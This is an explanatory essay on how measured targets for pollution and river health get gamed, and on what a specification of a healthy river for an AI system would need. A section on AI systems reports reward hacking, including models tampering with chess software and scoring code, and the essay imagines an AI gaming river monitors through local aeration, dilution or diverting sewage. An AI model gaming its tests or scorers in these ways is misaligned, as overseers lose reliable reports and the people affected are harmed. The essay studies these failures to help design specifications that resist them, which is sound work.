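The crudest way to meet a target is to falsify the reading. This has happened many times with air monitors in China, where officials' careers depend partly on pollution figures. People tampered with six automatic stations in the city of Linfen more than 100 times in a year, according to China Daily (2020). In Xi'an, local officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and took it out again when the readings became suspiciously low. Elsewhere people sprayed water around the sensors.

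In 2016 the central government transferred the operation of almost all its stations from cities to six private firms. It paid the firms itself and assigned each of them cities scattered across the country, so that they would not get too close to local officials. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, tested whether this worked. Cities could still hire the firms for other services, such as running monitors in industrial zones. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to the firm in charge of its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

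After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellite measurements showed no change. Penalties for air pollution also fell for firms within 15 km of a station, compared with firms 30 to 45 km away. Satellites measure air quality much less precisely than stations do, and Fisman and colleagues have no record of anyone agreeing to falsify data. Still, it is hard to see an innocent reason why buying a firm's equipment would clean the air only at that firm's monitors.

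Better instruments can prevent some of this. A sealed probe that records when someone opens it would have stopped the tampering with cotton, but it would not help if the person who maintains it hopes for a contract from the town he is checking.

### Cleaning only the measured place or time

An accurate pollution monitor can still mislead, because it measures only one place. Rivers make this easy to study, since a monitor detects pollution from factories upstream but not from those just downstream. He, Wang and Zhang (2020) used this difference in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* to study how officials responded when the readings became targets.

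They compared polluting firms just upstream and just downstream of 161 monitoring stations between 2000 and 2007. The government had chosen the sites for hydrological reasons, such as the depth and speed of the water, before the readings had any political importance. Firms on the two sides should therefore have been similar, and their productivity was similar until 2003. That year the government set water-quality targets for the stations and began to consider the readings when promoting officials.

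Over the whole period, firms just upstream emitted 52% to 57% less organic pollution than firms just downstream. To measure this, He and colleagues used chemical oxygen demand (COD), the oxygen needed to break down the waste in the water. Upstream firms had bought more treatment equipment and ran for fewer hours, and their productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) was at least 24% lower. The productivity gap opened in 2003 and did not appear in industries that pollute little, or around stations where the local leader had no prospect of promotion. It also faded beyond about 5 km upstream, where the river dilutes a factory's waste before it reaches the monitor.

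The target in this study did some good, since the readings reflected a real improvement upstream of the monitors. But it gave officials no reason to help people who lived just downstream. The gap between upstream and downstream was especially large at automated stations, which are harder to tamper with. From this, He and colleagues infer that officials had been manipulating the readings at manual stations. If they are right, making the readings harder to falsify led officials to clean the water, but only upstream of the monitors.

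Something similar happened with air quality. A study in the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) used satellite images to examine areas around monitors that China automated between 2012 and 2014. The chance of detecting industrial activity within 3 km of a monitor fell by 10.1% relative to unmonitored areas. Humidity near the monitors rose, which is consistent with people spraying water there.

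Adding monitoring sites leaves fewer stretches of water unmonitored. China's national network for rivers and lakes grew from 972 monitoring sections in 2015 to 3,646 in 2021–25, according to CWR's *China's "War on Pollution"*. Hou (2025) reports in *Nation to expand oversight of waters* that the environment ministry plans to add more than 200 tributaries and small water bodies by 2030.

Extra monitors don't help if polluters time their discharges well. *Pollution in the Rain* (Zhao and Yuan, 2026) studied daily readings from 147 automated stations between 2014 and 2019. These stations run continuously, so polluters can't wait for an unmonitored day. But an alarm goes off only when a pollutant's concentration passes a limit, and rain dilutes the river, so polluters can discharge more when it rains without setting off the alarm.

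Suppose, using invented figures, that the limit for COD is 20 mg per litre. In dry weather the river carries 10 cubic metres of water a second at 15 mg per litre, so the factories can add 50 grams of COD a second before they reach the limit. After a storm it carries 50 cubic metres a second at 5 mg per litre, so they can add 750 grams a second.

Zhao and Yuan found that COD fell after heavy rain at stations with little industry upstream and rose at stations with a lot. They conclude that factories were storing untreated waste in tanks and releasing it when it rained. They report that further tests ruled out dirt washed off streets and fields as the explanation. The practice dropped sharply when national inspectors came to a region and was back to normal within a month of their leaving. By a rough estimate, the factories released 75,000 tons of COD a year this way, equal to 43% of the reduction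 the government wanted from industry between 2016 and 2020.

Volkswagen automated this kind of evasion. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software controlled emissions properly only during the test, so accurate laboratory equipment recorded low nitrogen oxide emissions from cars that emitted up to 40 times the legal limit on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had noticed the difference by driving some of the cars with portable instruments in the boot.

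Better measurement can fix most problems caused by measuring in the wrong place or at the wrong time, though it costs money. Zhao and Yuan recommend a meter on every factory's outlet pipe, which would record the waste before rain dilutes it. The European Union has added road tests to its laboratory tests for new cars. Neither change requires a new definition of clean water or clean air.

### Meeting the target at the expense of something else

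On the Yangtze, regulators concentrated on COD. Chen, Kahn and colleagues point out in *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* that local officials then had little reason to spend money on reducing other, more harmful pollutants such as petroleum. Measuring COD perfectly would not have changed that. The rules were also stricter in some places than others, and polluting industry moved upstream, where its waste could harm more people on its way to the sea.

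England has a similar difficulty with storm overflows, pipes that release a mixture of rain and untreated sewage when the sewers fill up. Water companies have fitted them with monitors that record when each spill starts and stops. In 2024 the monitors recorded about 3.6 million hours of spills, a figure that newspapers and politicians use to judge the companies. The monitors don't record how much sewage came out or what it did to the river. A spill of 3,600 cubic metres lasts ten hours through a pipe that carries 100 litres a second, but one hour through a pipe that carries ten times as much. An AI system scored on hours could therefore improve its figures by fitting bigger pipes, although the sudden rush might do more harm to the fish.

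The official count treats the first 12 hours as one spill and each later 24-hour block with any sewage in it as another, so a ten-minute overflow and a 12-hour one both count once. But timers are cheap and reliable, and before regulators required them, nobody knew how often most overflows were spilling. The measure became risky only when people began to treat a fall in hours as the same thing as a cleaner river.

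Biodiversity net gain, an English planning rule, turns a more complicated value into a score. Since 2024 most developers have had to raise biodiversity by at least 10%, on their own land or elsewhere. They calculate the gain with an official metric that multiplies each habitat's area by scores for its distinctiveness and condition, and adjusts for location. The metric lowers the score of new habitats to account for the risk of failure and the years they need to grow.

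For example, ten hectares of poor grassland might score 2 for distinctiveness and 1 for condition, which makes 20 units, so the developer must provide 22. A flower-rich meadow might score 4 for distinctiveness and 3 for condition, or 12 units per hectare, which falls to 8 if the deductions for risk and time take off a third. A meadow of 2.75 hectares would then meet the target, leaving the developer more than seven of the ten hectares to build on.

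*Exploring the Ecological Outcomes of Mandatory Biodiversity Net Gain* (zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2021) found something like this in councils that had adopted the rule early. The area of open habitat in the developments it examined fell by 34%, and developers promised to make up for it with smaller, better habitats in later years. That exchange could be worthwhile if the new habitats are as good as the score implies. *England's Statutory Biodiversity Metric Enhances Plant, but Not Bird nor Butterfly, Biodiversity* (Marshall and colleagues, 2024) states its main finding in its title, so the score may be a poor guide for someone who cares about butterflies.

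A simpler problem is that developers may not deliver what they promise. *Lost Nature* (2024), a report for the campaign group Wild Justice, surveyed 42 new housing developments and found only about half of the ecological features that the developers had promised. These developments show the risk of giving credit for habitat that exists only on a plan, though not how well the 10% rule is working, because they received permission before it applied. Site inspections could fix this problem, but not the problem of deciding how much a rare orchid is worth relative to butterflies.

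Better instruments help least with this third kind of failure, because they can measure petroleum or the volume of a spill only after somebody has decided that these matter.

### AI systems and their scorers

AI researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score by exploiting how the score is calculated. Concern about this grew as systems became more capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained to get high scores from a second model, the scorer, which had learned to predict which answers people would like. It explains that a scorer might favour long answers because good answers are often long, and training would then make answers longer without making them better. According to the paper, its models were probably not powerful enough to manipulate the scorer deliberately, and its results might not apply to models that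 are.

By 2025 models were interfering with their tests. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to beat a strong chess program. When the models worked out that they couldn't win by legal moves, they often tampered with the game's software to register a win. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported that o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of 1,087 attempts at one set of software tasks and 30% of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks. METR noted that in the research tasks the model could read the code that calculated its score.

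*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating easier to count by altering programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, and GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version. Since honest success was impossible, this figure probably exaggerates how often the model would cheat in ordinary work. The figures from METR and *ImpossibleBench* also describe models that their developers have since replaced, and cheating rates vary so much between tasks that no single number describes a model.

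Scoring has not become easier since. In June 2026, METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but did not consider the figures robust. In August 2026, after investigating an incident involving OpenAI's agents, METR reported that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how a scorer worked.

In most of these cases the model alters the reading, because a program's score is software that the model can often change. An oxygen probe bolted to a bridge is harder to tamper with. But an AI managing the river would receive the probe's readings through a computer, and a town would be unwise to let the same AI maintain that computer.

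### What polluters can and can't show about AI

Firms and officials have in effect searched for loopholes in physical measures for decades, and an AI could use some of the same ones. A water monitor misses waste released just downstream of it, whether a factory manager or a machine chose the site. Rain dilutes waste, so either could release more of it without exceeding a concentration limit. The Chinese studies also suggest that problems can begin as soon as people are judged on a measure, since officials began to favour the water upstream of the monitors in the same year that their careers came to depend on it. A measure's good record before anyone was scored on it is therefore weak evidence that it will remain reliable.

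The studies provide much less evidence of how often an AI system would use a loophole. A factory dumps waste to save money, but an AI system running a town's sewage works has no shareholders and may treat the sewage if that is the easiest way to get a good reading. Other differences make AI more worrying. A manager who orders staff to dump waste at night risks prison, and any of them may talk. Volkswagen's engineers needed years and a lot of secrecy to cheat on emissions tests. A capable AI system could compare millions of plans without telling anyone, and the more plans it compares, the more the tail of the error distribution matters.

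Field studies also miss any evasion that left no trace. Fisman and colleagues needed satellites, and the researchers in West Virginia needed instruments that Volkswagen's software did not recognise. The study by He and colleagues relied on firms' own reports of their emissions, which the researchers consider fairly honest because Chinese law forbids regulators to punish a firm on the basis of them. In each case, the evidence came from a second measure that nobody gained by improving. If a town added its second measure to the system's score to make the score more accurate, it would lose that way of detecting evasion.

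## How ecologists define and score the health of a river

Even when nobody manipulates them, pollution readings show only whether the water is clean, and a river can have clean water and almost no life. A straight concrete channel with a weir at each end, fed by a spring, could have excellent oxygen and ammonia levels. But it would have no gravel for trout to spawn in, no slack water for them to shelter in and no insects for them to eat. In *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same* (1996), the American ecologist James Karr complained that regulators behaved as if "distilled water running down concrete conduits" were their goal.

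Karr, Fausch and colleagues (1986), in *Assessing Biological Integrity in Running Waters*, group the things river life depends on into five categories: the food supply (such as falling leaves), water quality, habitat, the pattern of floods and low flows, and the way species compete with, eat and infect each other. They cite a US government survey of damaged streams, in which chemical problems had reduced the potential for fish in 56% of the streams, poor habitat in 50% and altered flow in 67%. Many streams had several problems, and improving the chemistry of such a stream may achieve little if the fish still have nowhere to breed.

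A healthy place can also have poor readings. Swamps are often naturally low in oxygen, so a single oxygen limit for all waters would wrongly classify an unharmed swamp as unhealthy. To judge either the channel or the swamp, ecologists need a definition of health that includes more than chemistry.

### Integrity, vigour and the argument about "health"

Karr's preferred standard is *biological integrity*, which a river has if it can support a community of organisms whose species, diversity and functioning are comparable to those of the region's natural habitat. To apply this definition, an ecologist first has to work out what the natural habitat would contain.

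Few rivers in farmed or built-up country could meet that standard, and Karr uses "health" for a less strict one. It allows people to farm a valley or fish its river as long as they don't spoil the place for future use or damage other places. The town's river could therefore be healthy without having integrity. Karr thinks most modern farming and urban land use fails even this standard.

The ecological economist Robert Costanza defines health by how an ecosystem performs, without comparing it to a natural original. Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, look for three properties:

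- *Vigour* is the system's activity, such as how much plant material it produces in a year.
- *Organisation* is the number and variety of its parts and of the connections between them.
- *Resilience* is its ability to keep the other two under stress.

A system with almost no vigour is "crystallised", like a rock. One with almost no organisation is "eutrophic", like a pond full of fertiliser and algae, and one with almost no resilience is "brittle", like a plantation.

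Vigour is fairly easy to measure. For organisation, Costanza and Mageau suggest average mutual information, a quantity from information theory that shows how far knowing where a unit of food came from helps to predict where it goes:

AMI = Σ (Tᵢⱼ ÷ T) × log₂ (Tᵢⱼ × T ÷ (Tᵢ × Tⱼ))

Tᵢⱼ is the food that passes from i to j in a year, Tᵢ is everything that leaves i, Tⱼ is everything that enters j, and T is the total. Suppose mayflies and snails each supply a total of 50 units of food to two kinds of fish. If one fish eats only mayflies and the other only snails, the AMI is 1 bit. If both fish eat equal amounts of each, it is zero. The species are the same in both cases, but the first food web counts as more organised. It is also more fragile, because a fish that eats only mayflies starves without them. Costanza and Mageau therefore want a healthy system to keep some redundancy.

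Resilience is the hardest to measure. Costanza (2012) divides the greatest stress from which a system can recover by the time it takes to recover. A river that survives losing 80% of its flow and recovers in 20 months scores 4, and one that survives losing only 60% but recovers in six months scores 10. The second river is more resilient by this definition, even though a drought that removed 70% of the flow would ruin it but not the first. Finding the greatest stress by experiment could destroy the river, so Costanza and Mageau expect ecologists to rely on simulations.

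Costanza earlier proposed multiplying vigour, organisation and resilience into one index. Karr (1999), in *Defining and measuring river health*, objects that sewage worms below an outfall would count as healthy, because hardly anything could disturb them further. That objection fails against a product, because a mass of worms has very little organisation, and a factor near zero keeps the whole score low. Karr's example of lakes is a stronger objection. A clear mountain lake may naturally have few species and little plant growth. On invented scales from 0 to 10, it might get 2 for vigour, 3 for organisation and 6 for resilience, which multiply to 36. A lake that fertiliser has enriched without destroying its diversity might get 8, 5 and 5, which multiply to 200. An AI system that pursued this index would have a reason to fertilise the mountain lake.

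Other critics reject the idea of ecosystem health altogether. Glenn Suter, an American specialist in ecological risk, argued in 1993 that health belongs to organisms and that nobody can observe it in an ecosystem. Natural selection shaped the parts of an animal to keep it alive, so a doctor can say what a heart is for, but nothing similar shaped the parts of a river to keep the river going. If a flood kills a year's young trout but leaves fresh gravel in which later trout will spawn, it isn't obvious whether the river has been ill. The British ecologist Peter Calow distinguished a weak sense of health, in which a system is in its expected condition, from a strong sense, in which something actively returns it to that condition. He thought the strong sense would need a control over the whole system that ecosystems lack.

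Karr replies that no dictionary requires such a control, and that people call an economy healthy without thinking it is an animal. He thinks the word is useful because the public understands it, provided ecologists define it and find ways to measure it. This is a good defence of the word, but it doesn't supply an objective standard, because what counts as a healthy economy also depends partly on what people want from it. The Canadian ecologist David Rapport accepts this in *Evaluating ecosystem health*, where he writes that there are no strictly objective criteria for health even in people, and that doctors also combine established norms with judgements about what is desirable.

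### Twelve scores for a stream's fish

In 1981 Karr published a way to score a stream by its fish, which became known as the *index of biotic integrity*. Fish live for years, eat many kinds of food and move around, so they respond to conditions that a water sample can miss. *Assessment of Biotic Integrity Using Fish Communities* recommends netting about 100 metres of a small stream, preferably in early summer. A biologist then compares the catch with what a stream of that size in that region should contain. Each of 12 measures gets 5 points if it is close to that expectation, 3 if somewhat off and 1 if far off.

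The table shows Karr's results, with points in brackets, for two similar-sized headwater streams in Indiana farmland and for Jordan Creek in Illinois. Darters are small fish that live on the stream bed, where suckers also feed. Green sunfish thrive in damaged streams. "Sensitive" species are the first to disappear as human influence grows.

| Measure | Station 6 | Wertz Woods | Jordan Creek |
|---|---|---|---|
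| Fish species | 6 (3) | 9 (5) | 18 (5) |
| Fish caught | 63 (3) | 122 (5) | 153 (5) |
| Darter species | 0 (1) | 1 (3) | 3 (5) |
| Sunfish species, except green sunfish | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 3 (5) |
| Sucker species | 0 (1) | 1 (3) | 3 (5) |
| Sensitive species | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 4 (5) |
| Fish that eat almost anything | 57% (1) | 16% (5) | 5% (5) |
| Insect-eating minnows | 43% (5) | 66% (5) | 42% (5) |
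| Green sunfish | 0% (5) | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| Top predators | 0% (1) | 0% (1) | 3% (3) |
| Hybrids | 0% (5) | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| Diseased or deformed fish | 0% (5) | 0% (5) | 0% (5) |
| **Total** | **32, poor** | **44, fair** | **58, excellent** |

Wertz Woods has a natural channel beside a small wood, while the stream at Station 6 runs through intensively managed land. The index ranks Wertz Woods higher, as most anglers would. It also keeps the 12 separate scores, which can help ecologists find the cause of a stream's poor health. In other work by Karr's group, sewage changed the number of fish and what they ate, while habitat damage mostly affected darters.

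Some points are less informative than they look. Station 6 gets full marks for having no green sunfish, but it has no sunfish at all. The cut-offs also changed. By 1986 insect-eating minnows had to exceed 45% of the catch to earn 5 points, which would lower Jordan Creek's score from 58 to 56, in the gap between "good" and "excellent". Karr had left gaps between the classes so that biologists could use their judgment, and he hesitated to publish any boundaries because people might accept them uncritically.

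Karr and colleagues say the measures reflect a stream's integrity but don't constitute it, as a blood pressure reading reflects a patient's health. In the terms of the pointers problem, integrity is a latent variable. Someone could therefore raise the score without improving the stream. At Station 6, 36 of the 63 fish were minnows that eat almost anything. If a system removed 30 of them with nets, their share would fall to 18% and the stream would gain four points. It might lose two points for having fewer fish, but its total would still rise, even though the stream would have about half as many fish and no new species.

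### The European ratio and its five classes

The European Union's Water Framework Directive, a law of 2000 that Britain kept after leaving the EU, uses a different method. For each group of organisms in a river, such as fish or invertebrates, biologists divide what they observe by what they would expect in the near-natural reference condition. If they find 18 species of invertebrates where they expect 24, the ratio is 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75. A river in its reference condition scores about 1.

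In practice, English officials count families of invertebrates instead of species. They also score each family for its sensitivity to pollution and compare the average score with the expected average. The 2015 Directions set the limits.

| Class | Number of families, ratio at least | Average sensitivity, ratio at least |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Good | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Moderate | 0.56 | 0.72 |
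| Poor | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Bad | below 0.47 | below 0.59 |

The river has 18 of the 24 expected families, which rates as good. But if its families have an average sensitivity of 5.2 and the expected average is 6.5, the second ratio is 0.80, which rates as only moderate. The lower of the two results counts, so the invertebrates as a whole are rated moderate.

The same principle applies between elements. Under the directive, the worst element determines the river's overall rating, so plentiful mayflies can't compensate for missing fish. Karr's index instead adds up its measures, so the plentiful insect-eaters at Wertz Woods can offset the missing predators in its total score.

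Because a river fails overall if it fails on any one element, the result is sensitive to errors. Suppose a river is truly good on five elements, and each test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly failing it. The river passes all five with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten elements, it would pass only 35% of the time. A country that tests more elements may therefore report worse rivers than a neighbour whose rivers are in the same condition.

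The rule is much better at detecting unhealthy rivers. If one of the five elements truly fails, and each test is wrong 10% of the time in either direction, the river passes only when that test misses the problem and the other four are right. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 7%. The rule therefore misses few problems, but it produces many false alarms.

A low overall pass rate can also result from real failures on different tests. Defra, the environment ministry, reports that in 2019, 76% of English rivers were rated good for invertebrates and 45% for plants and algae. If these results and the earlier ones for ammonia (92%), oxygen (82%) and fish (43%) were independent, about 11% of rivers would pass all five tests. UKCEH's *Poor health scores our rivers mask biodiversity improvements experts tell Defra* reports that 14% of rivers actually had good ecological status that year. Real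 results are not independent and the agency doesn't run every test on every river, but the calculation shows how the overall pass rate can be much lower than the rate for any single test.

### The latest results

A 2025 European Commission report found that 39.5% of the EU's surface waters had good ecological status and 26.8% had good chemical status. JNCC's *Surface water status* reports that 33% of the UK's surface waters had good or high ecological status in 2024, but this figure predates the results of England's 2025 classification, which gave the 14.3% already mentioned. Government Technology's *EA using data to improve rivers and lakes* reports England's other classes as 65.4% moderate, 17% poor, 3.1% bad and 0.1% high, the last being about five of 4,658 water bodies.

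The chemical result was worse, with every surface water body in England failing, as Neill (2026) reported in the *Guardian*. Chemical status is separate from ecological status and has its own list of substances, and a river fails if it exceeds the standard for any one of them. A few substances on the list are almost everywhere, including mercury, much of which came from burning coal, and brominated flame retardants, which manufacturers once added to furniture and electronics. These substances break down very slowly or not at all, travel long distances and build up in fish.

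The standards are also strict, partly to protect people who eat the fish. The limit for the flame retardants is 0.0085 micrograms per kilogram of fish, or about one gram in 118,000 tonnes, and almost any fish that a laboratory tests will exceed it.

The chemical status of a river can depend heavily on the standards and methods used to assess it. In 2016 the Environment Agency gave 97% of England's surface waters good chemical status. In 2019 it gave none that status, mainly because it had started to use new standards and more sensitive techniques. The European Environment Agency estimated in 2024 that 80% of Europe's surface waters would have good chemical status if the most widespread persistent chemicals were not counted.

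These failures still matter to people who eat a lot of fish, but they don't help distinguish one English river from another, and a river manager can do almost nothing about them. The official target date for good status is December 2027, with later dates for some chemicals, but England's 2022 river plans did not expect waters to recover from the most persistent chemicals until 2063. If a town set its AI system a target of good chemical status by next year, the system could not achieve it by repairing the sewage works.

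Ecologists also disagree about whether the ecological classes are useful. Scientists at the UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology told the government that poor scores hide gains in wildlife. They propose a biodiversity audit that, alongside standards for chemicals and human health, could eventually replace the present system. Such an audit would not provide the wider monitoring that the Rivers Trust has called for, since a river can gain insects while containing chemicals that nobody has tested for.

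### What would live here without us

The expected number in the earlier example, 24, has to be estimated, because nobody can observe the town's river as it would be without the town. The directive allows governments to base the estimate on similar undisturbed sites, models, historical records or, if those can't be used, expert judgement.

British biologists built a model called RIVPACS from surveys of about 700 of the least damaged river sites they could find. It sorts those sites into groups by their invertebrates, then uses physical features such as altitude, slope, width and bed material to estimate the chance that a new site belongs to each group. Suppose the town's river has a 75% chance of belonging to group A and a 25% chance of belonging to group B, and one family of caddisflies lives at 80% of the sites in A and 40% of those in B. The chance of finding that family in a healthy version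 of the river is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70%. Adding up these chances for every family gives the expected number of families.

The method depends on the quality of its reference sites. Mountain streams can be nearly untouched, but people have farmed around, dredged and straightened almost every lowland river in England, so the best remaining lowland site may still be in poor condition. Karr had the same difficulty in North America, where many regions had no excellent sites left. A model built on damaged sites will set the standard too low, so rivers will score too well.

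A river can look natural even though people have reshaped it. Restorers had often copied streams in the eastern United States that wind between high banks of fine soil, taking that shape to be natural. In 2008 the geologists Robert Walter and Dorothy Merritts reported in *Science* that much of that soil had settled behind mill dams, tens of thousands of which settlers had built by 1840. Before the dams, many of the valleys had held small, branching channels in broad wetlands.

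In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly named a related problem *shifting baseline syndrome*. Each generation of scientists tends to treat the fish stocks at the start of its careers as normal, and so fails to notice earlier losses. Suppose a river loses about a fifth of its invertebrate families in each generation, going from 25 to 20, then 16, then 13. The river now scores 0.81 (13 ÷ 16), or "high", against the count at the start of the latest generation, but 0.52 (13 ÷ 25), or "poor", against the original count. Written records help to prevent this, but only for species that people counted.

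Climate change creates the opposite problem, because the old baseline may become unreachable. Suppose six of the 24 expected families can't survive in warmer water, and the river now has 16. The ratio is 16 ÷ 24, or 0.67, just below "good". If ecologists remove the six from the list, it becomes 16 ÷ 18, or 0.89, which is "high". The first score records a real loss, but using it to judge the river's managers would blame them for something they can't fix. Removing the six families is fair to the managers, but if officials revise the list every decade, a river could lose most of its original species and still be rated "high" throughout. Ecologists could publish both scores, although a single headline figure could use only one.

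### What DNA and continuous sensors have changed

Animals shed skin, slime and droppings, so a bottle of river water contains traces of their DNA. A laboratory surveys this *environmental DNA* by filtering the water, copying a short stretch of DNA that differs between species, reading its sequence and comparing it with a library of known sequences. Ecologists in England have used the method to find great crested newts since 2014. The Environment Agency has also switched to DNA for diatoms, which saves its staff hours at a microscope.

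Testing river water for DNA is good at finding rare or shy species, and nobody has to catch them. But DNA can drift for miles, so a trout's DNA may come from a healthier stretch upstream. Sewage also carries DNA from fish that people have eaten. The method gives only a rough idea of how many fish there are, and doesn't reveal their age or condition. For Karr's index, it could supply the lists of species but not the share of fish with tumours. It would also usually miss hybrids, because the standard tests read DNA that fish inherit only from their mothers.

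A more sensitive method can also spoil the comparison with the reference condition. RIVPACS predicts what a biologist will catch in a few minutes with a hand net. If it predicts 24 families, and the net finds 18 but a DNA test finds 27, the ratio of found to predicted families rises from 0.75 to 1.13 with no change in the river. For a fair comparison, biologists have to survey the reference sites again with the new method, but those sites have warmed since the original surveys.

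Continuous sensors have changed chemical monitoring more. Monthly sampling gives 12 readings a year, while a probe that measures every 15 minutes gives about 35,000. Suppose oxygen is below its limit for 15% of the year, which breaks the 10% rule. Twelve visits at random times would have a 14% chance of missing every low period. Real samplers are more likely to miss them, because they usually come during the day, and oxygen in a weedy river is lowest just before dawn. Under the Environment Act 2021, English water companies must monitor water quality continuously above and below their sewage works and storm overflows, and they have begun a roll-out due to last until 2035.

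Every 15 minutes, the sensors measure oxygen, ammonia, temperature, acidity and cloudiness. Nearly all of these belong to water quality, which is only one of the five groups of conditions that river life depends on, so the concrete channel would get excellent readings. The probes need regular cleaning because algae grow on them and make the readings drift.

### Which choices belong to science

Karr and colleagues point out that every measure of water quality involves judgement, including chemical limits that look objective. Evidence can partly settle most of the choices behind the scores, so the scores aren't arbitrary.

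| Question | What scientists can find out | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| What lives in the river now? | most of it, with enough surveys | how much to spend on looking |
| What would live there without disturbance? | an estimate from models and records | which disturbances count, and since when |
| How far from that is too far? | what the river loses at each stage | how much loss is acceptable |
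| How should the results be combined? | how often each rule passes bad rivers and fails good ones | which mistake is worse |
| Should the baseline follow the climate? | which species can still survive there | whether an unavoidable loss should lower the score |

The third question affects the headline figures most. Officials set the limit for "good" at 0.68 to match the directive's description of good status, a slight departure from undisturbed conditions. A river doesn't suddenly collapse at that score, and a society more willing to accept damaged rivers could have chosen 0.5. Karr calls the decision about whether such losses are acceptable "certainly a 'value' decision", though one that people should make knowing the consequences. Costanza and Mageau say that the weights in any overall measure of health also reflect values, and want everyone with an interest in an ecosystem to help choose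 those weights.

The directive allows for human wishes that conflict with nature. A government can classify a river as "heavily modified" if restoring it would do serious harm to uses such as navigation, flood protection or water supply. The river then has to reach only "good ecological potential", the best condition that is realistic while the use continues. For example, a river can keep a lock that barges need, and ecologists will assess its condition with the lock in place.

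People can also change their minds about such uses. In the 1960s, engineers turned Florida's winding, 103-mile Kissimmee River into a 56-mile canal to control floods. The canal worked, but it drained the marshes, and most of the waterfowl left. Karr reports that citizens began calling for the river's restoration soon after the canal was finished. Engineers later filled in about 22 miles of it and completed the restoration in 2021.

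## What a specification of a healthy river would have to contain

A town's first attempt at a specification for its river might cover only three quantities at three monitoring stations. Oxygen must be above 60% of saturation and ammonia below 0.6 mg per litre for at least 90% of the time, and *E. coli* must be below 1,000 per 100 ml in 95% of samples. Anglers and swimmers could both support that, but a system could satisfy it in at least five ways that they wouldn't want:

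- It could build a small treatment unit around each station, which bubbles air and disinfects only the water that reaches the instruments.
- It could dilute the pollution with clean water from another river.
- It could pipe the town's sewage into the next valley.
- It could add enough chlorine to kill everything in the river. Chlorine destroys ammonia as well as bacteria, and oxygen stays high when nothing is left alive to breathe it.
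- It could close every farm upstream, if the farms cause most of the pollution.

The town can block each of these with another clause, but somebody then has to check that clause.

### The whole river, for long enough

Bubbling air into water can be a legitimate way to meet an oxygen standard as well as a way to game one. A barrage in Cardiff turned a tidal bay into a freshwater lake, and the *Cardiff Bay Barrage Act 1993* requires the lake to contain at least 5 mg of oxygen per litre "at all times" unless the regulator sets another standard. Arup's *Cardiff Bay aeration system* describes the equipment installed to meet this requirement. According to Cardiff Harbour Authority's *Environmental monitoring*, the standard protects salmon and sea trout passing through the bay. It applies to the water in the bay, not just the water around the probes.

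The authority takes readings at nine places every 15 minutes. One year, nearly all the low readings came from a single site on the River Ely, according to the Cardiff Bay Advisory Committee's *CBAC Annual Meeting Mins 6 Sep*. Three stations elsewhere could have missed the problem. The town's limits should therefore apply to the whole river, and people should check them at extra places that the system can't predict. This requires paying someone to collect water samples, and the checks can still miss a short spill between visits.

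The specification needs a different clause to deal with dilution. Suppose the river carries 5 cubic metres of water a second with 0.9 mg of ammonia per litre, or 4.5 grams of ammonia a second. The system brings in 4 cubic metres a second from a river in the next valley, at 0.1 mg per litre. The concentration in the first river falls to 0.54 mg per litre and it passes, although it now carries 4.9 grams of ammonia a second. The flow in the other river drops from 6 cubic metres a second to 2. Its sewage works adds 1.2 grams of ammonia a second, which used to bring the concentration to 0.3 mg per litre and now brings it to 0.7, so that river fails.

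In the 1970s, American firms proposed adding water to rivers to dilute their pollution enough to meet water quality standards. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replied in a memo, *Use of Low Flow Augmentation By Point Sources To Meet Water Quality Standards*, that dilution lowers the concentration of a pollutant but not the amount. It also warned that moving water could harm the river it came from and erode the one it went to. A specification should therefore limit the total amount of each pollutant as well as its concentration. Measuring the amount from a sewage pipe takes a flow meter and a probe. Measuring the amount from a field is much harder, because rain washes pollutants off it in too many places to meter.

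A limit on the total doesn't stop the system from piping sewage to the next valley, so the specification also has to cover what leaves the catchment, the land that drains into the river. *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), the Water Framework Directive, requires governments to coordinate their measures across a whole river basin. The town could check for missing waste with a mass balance. If 10 tonnes of phosphorus enter its sewage works each year, and 2 go into the river and 7 into the sludge, 1 tonne is unaccounted for.

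Harm can also cross the boundary without any pollution. The lake in Cardiff covered mudflats where wading birds had fed. In 2006 Niall Burton and colleagues reported that redshank that moved to a nearby estuary struggled to maintain their weight and survived less well than before. Measuring oxygen could not have detected this. *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) gives a similar example from transport. Self-driving technology can cut a car's operating emissions by about 21%, but self-driving electric cars may cause 8% more emissions than ordinary electric ones once researchers include manufacturing and extra journeys. Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to write down a system's boundaries, the people it affects and the period that matters before they start building a model.

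That period has to be long enough for slow harm to appear. A system judged after a year could let phosphorus settle in the mud, where it may keep feeding algae for decades. Salmon take several years to complete their life cycle, so even a five-year test covers only about one generation. Confirming that no harm occurred may also take decades. In Cardiff, the law provided for monitoring groundwater around the bay and for compensation if it damaged property. After 20 years of measurements, only deep groundwater levels had changed and no property had been damaged, according to Cardiff Harbour Authority's *Groundwater Protection Scheme*.

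### Life, flow and recovery

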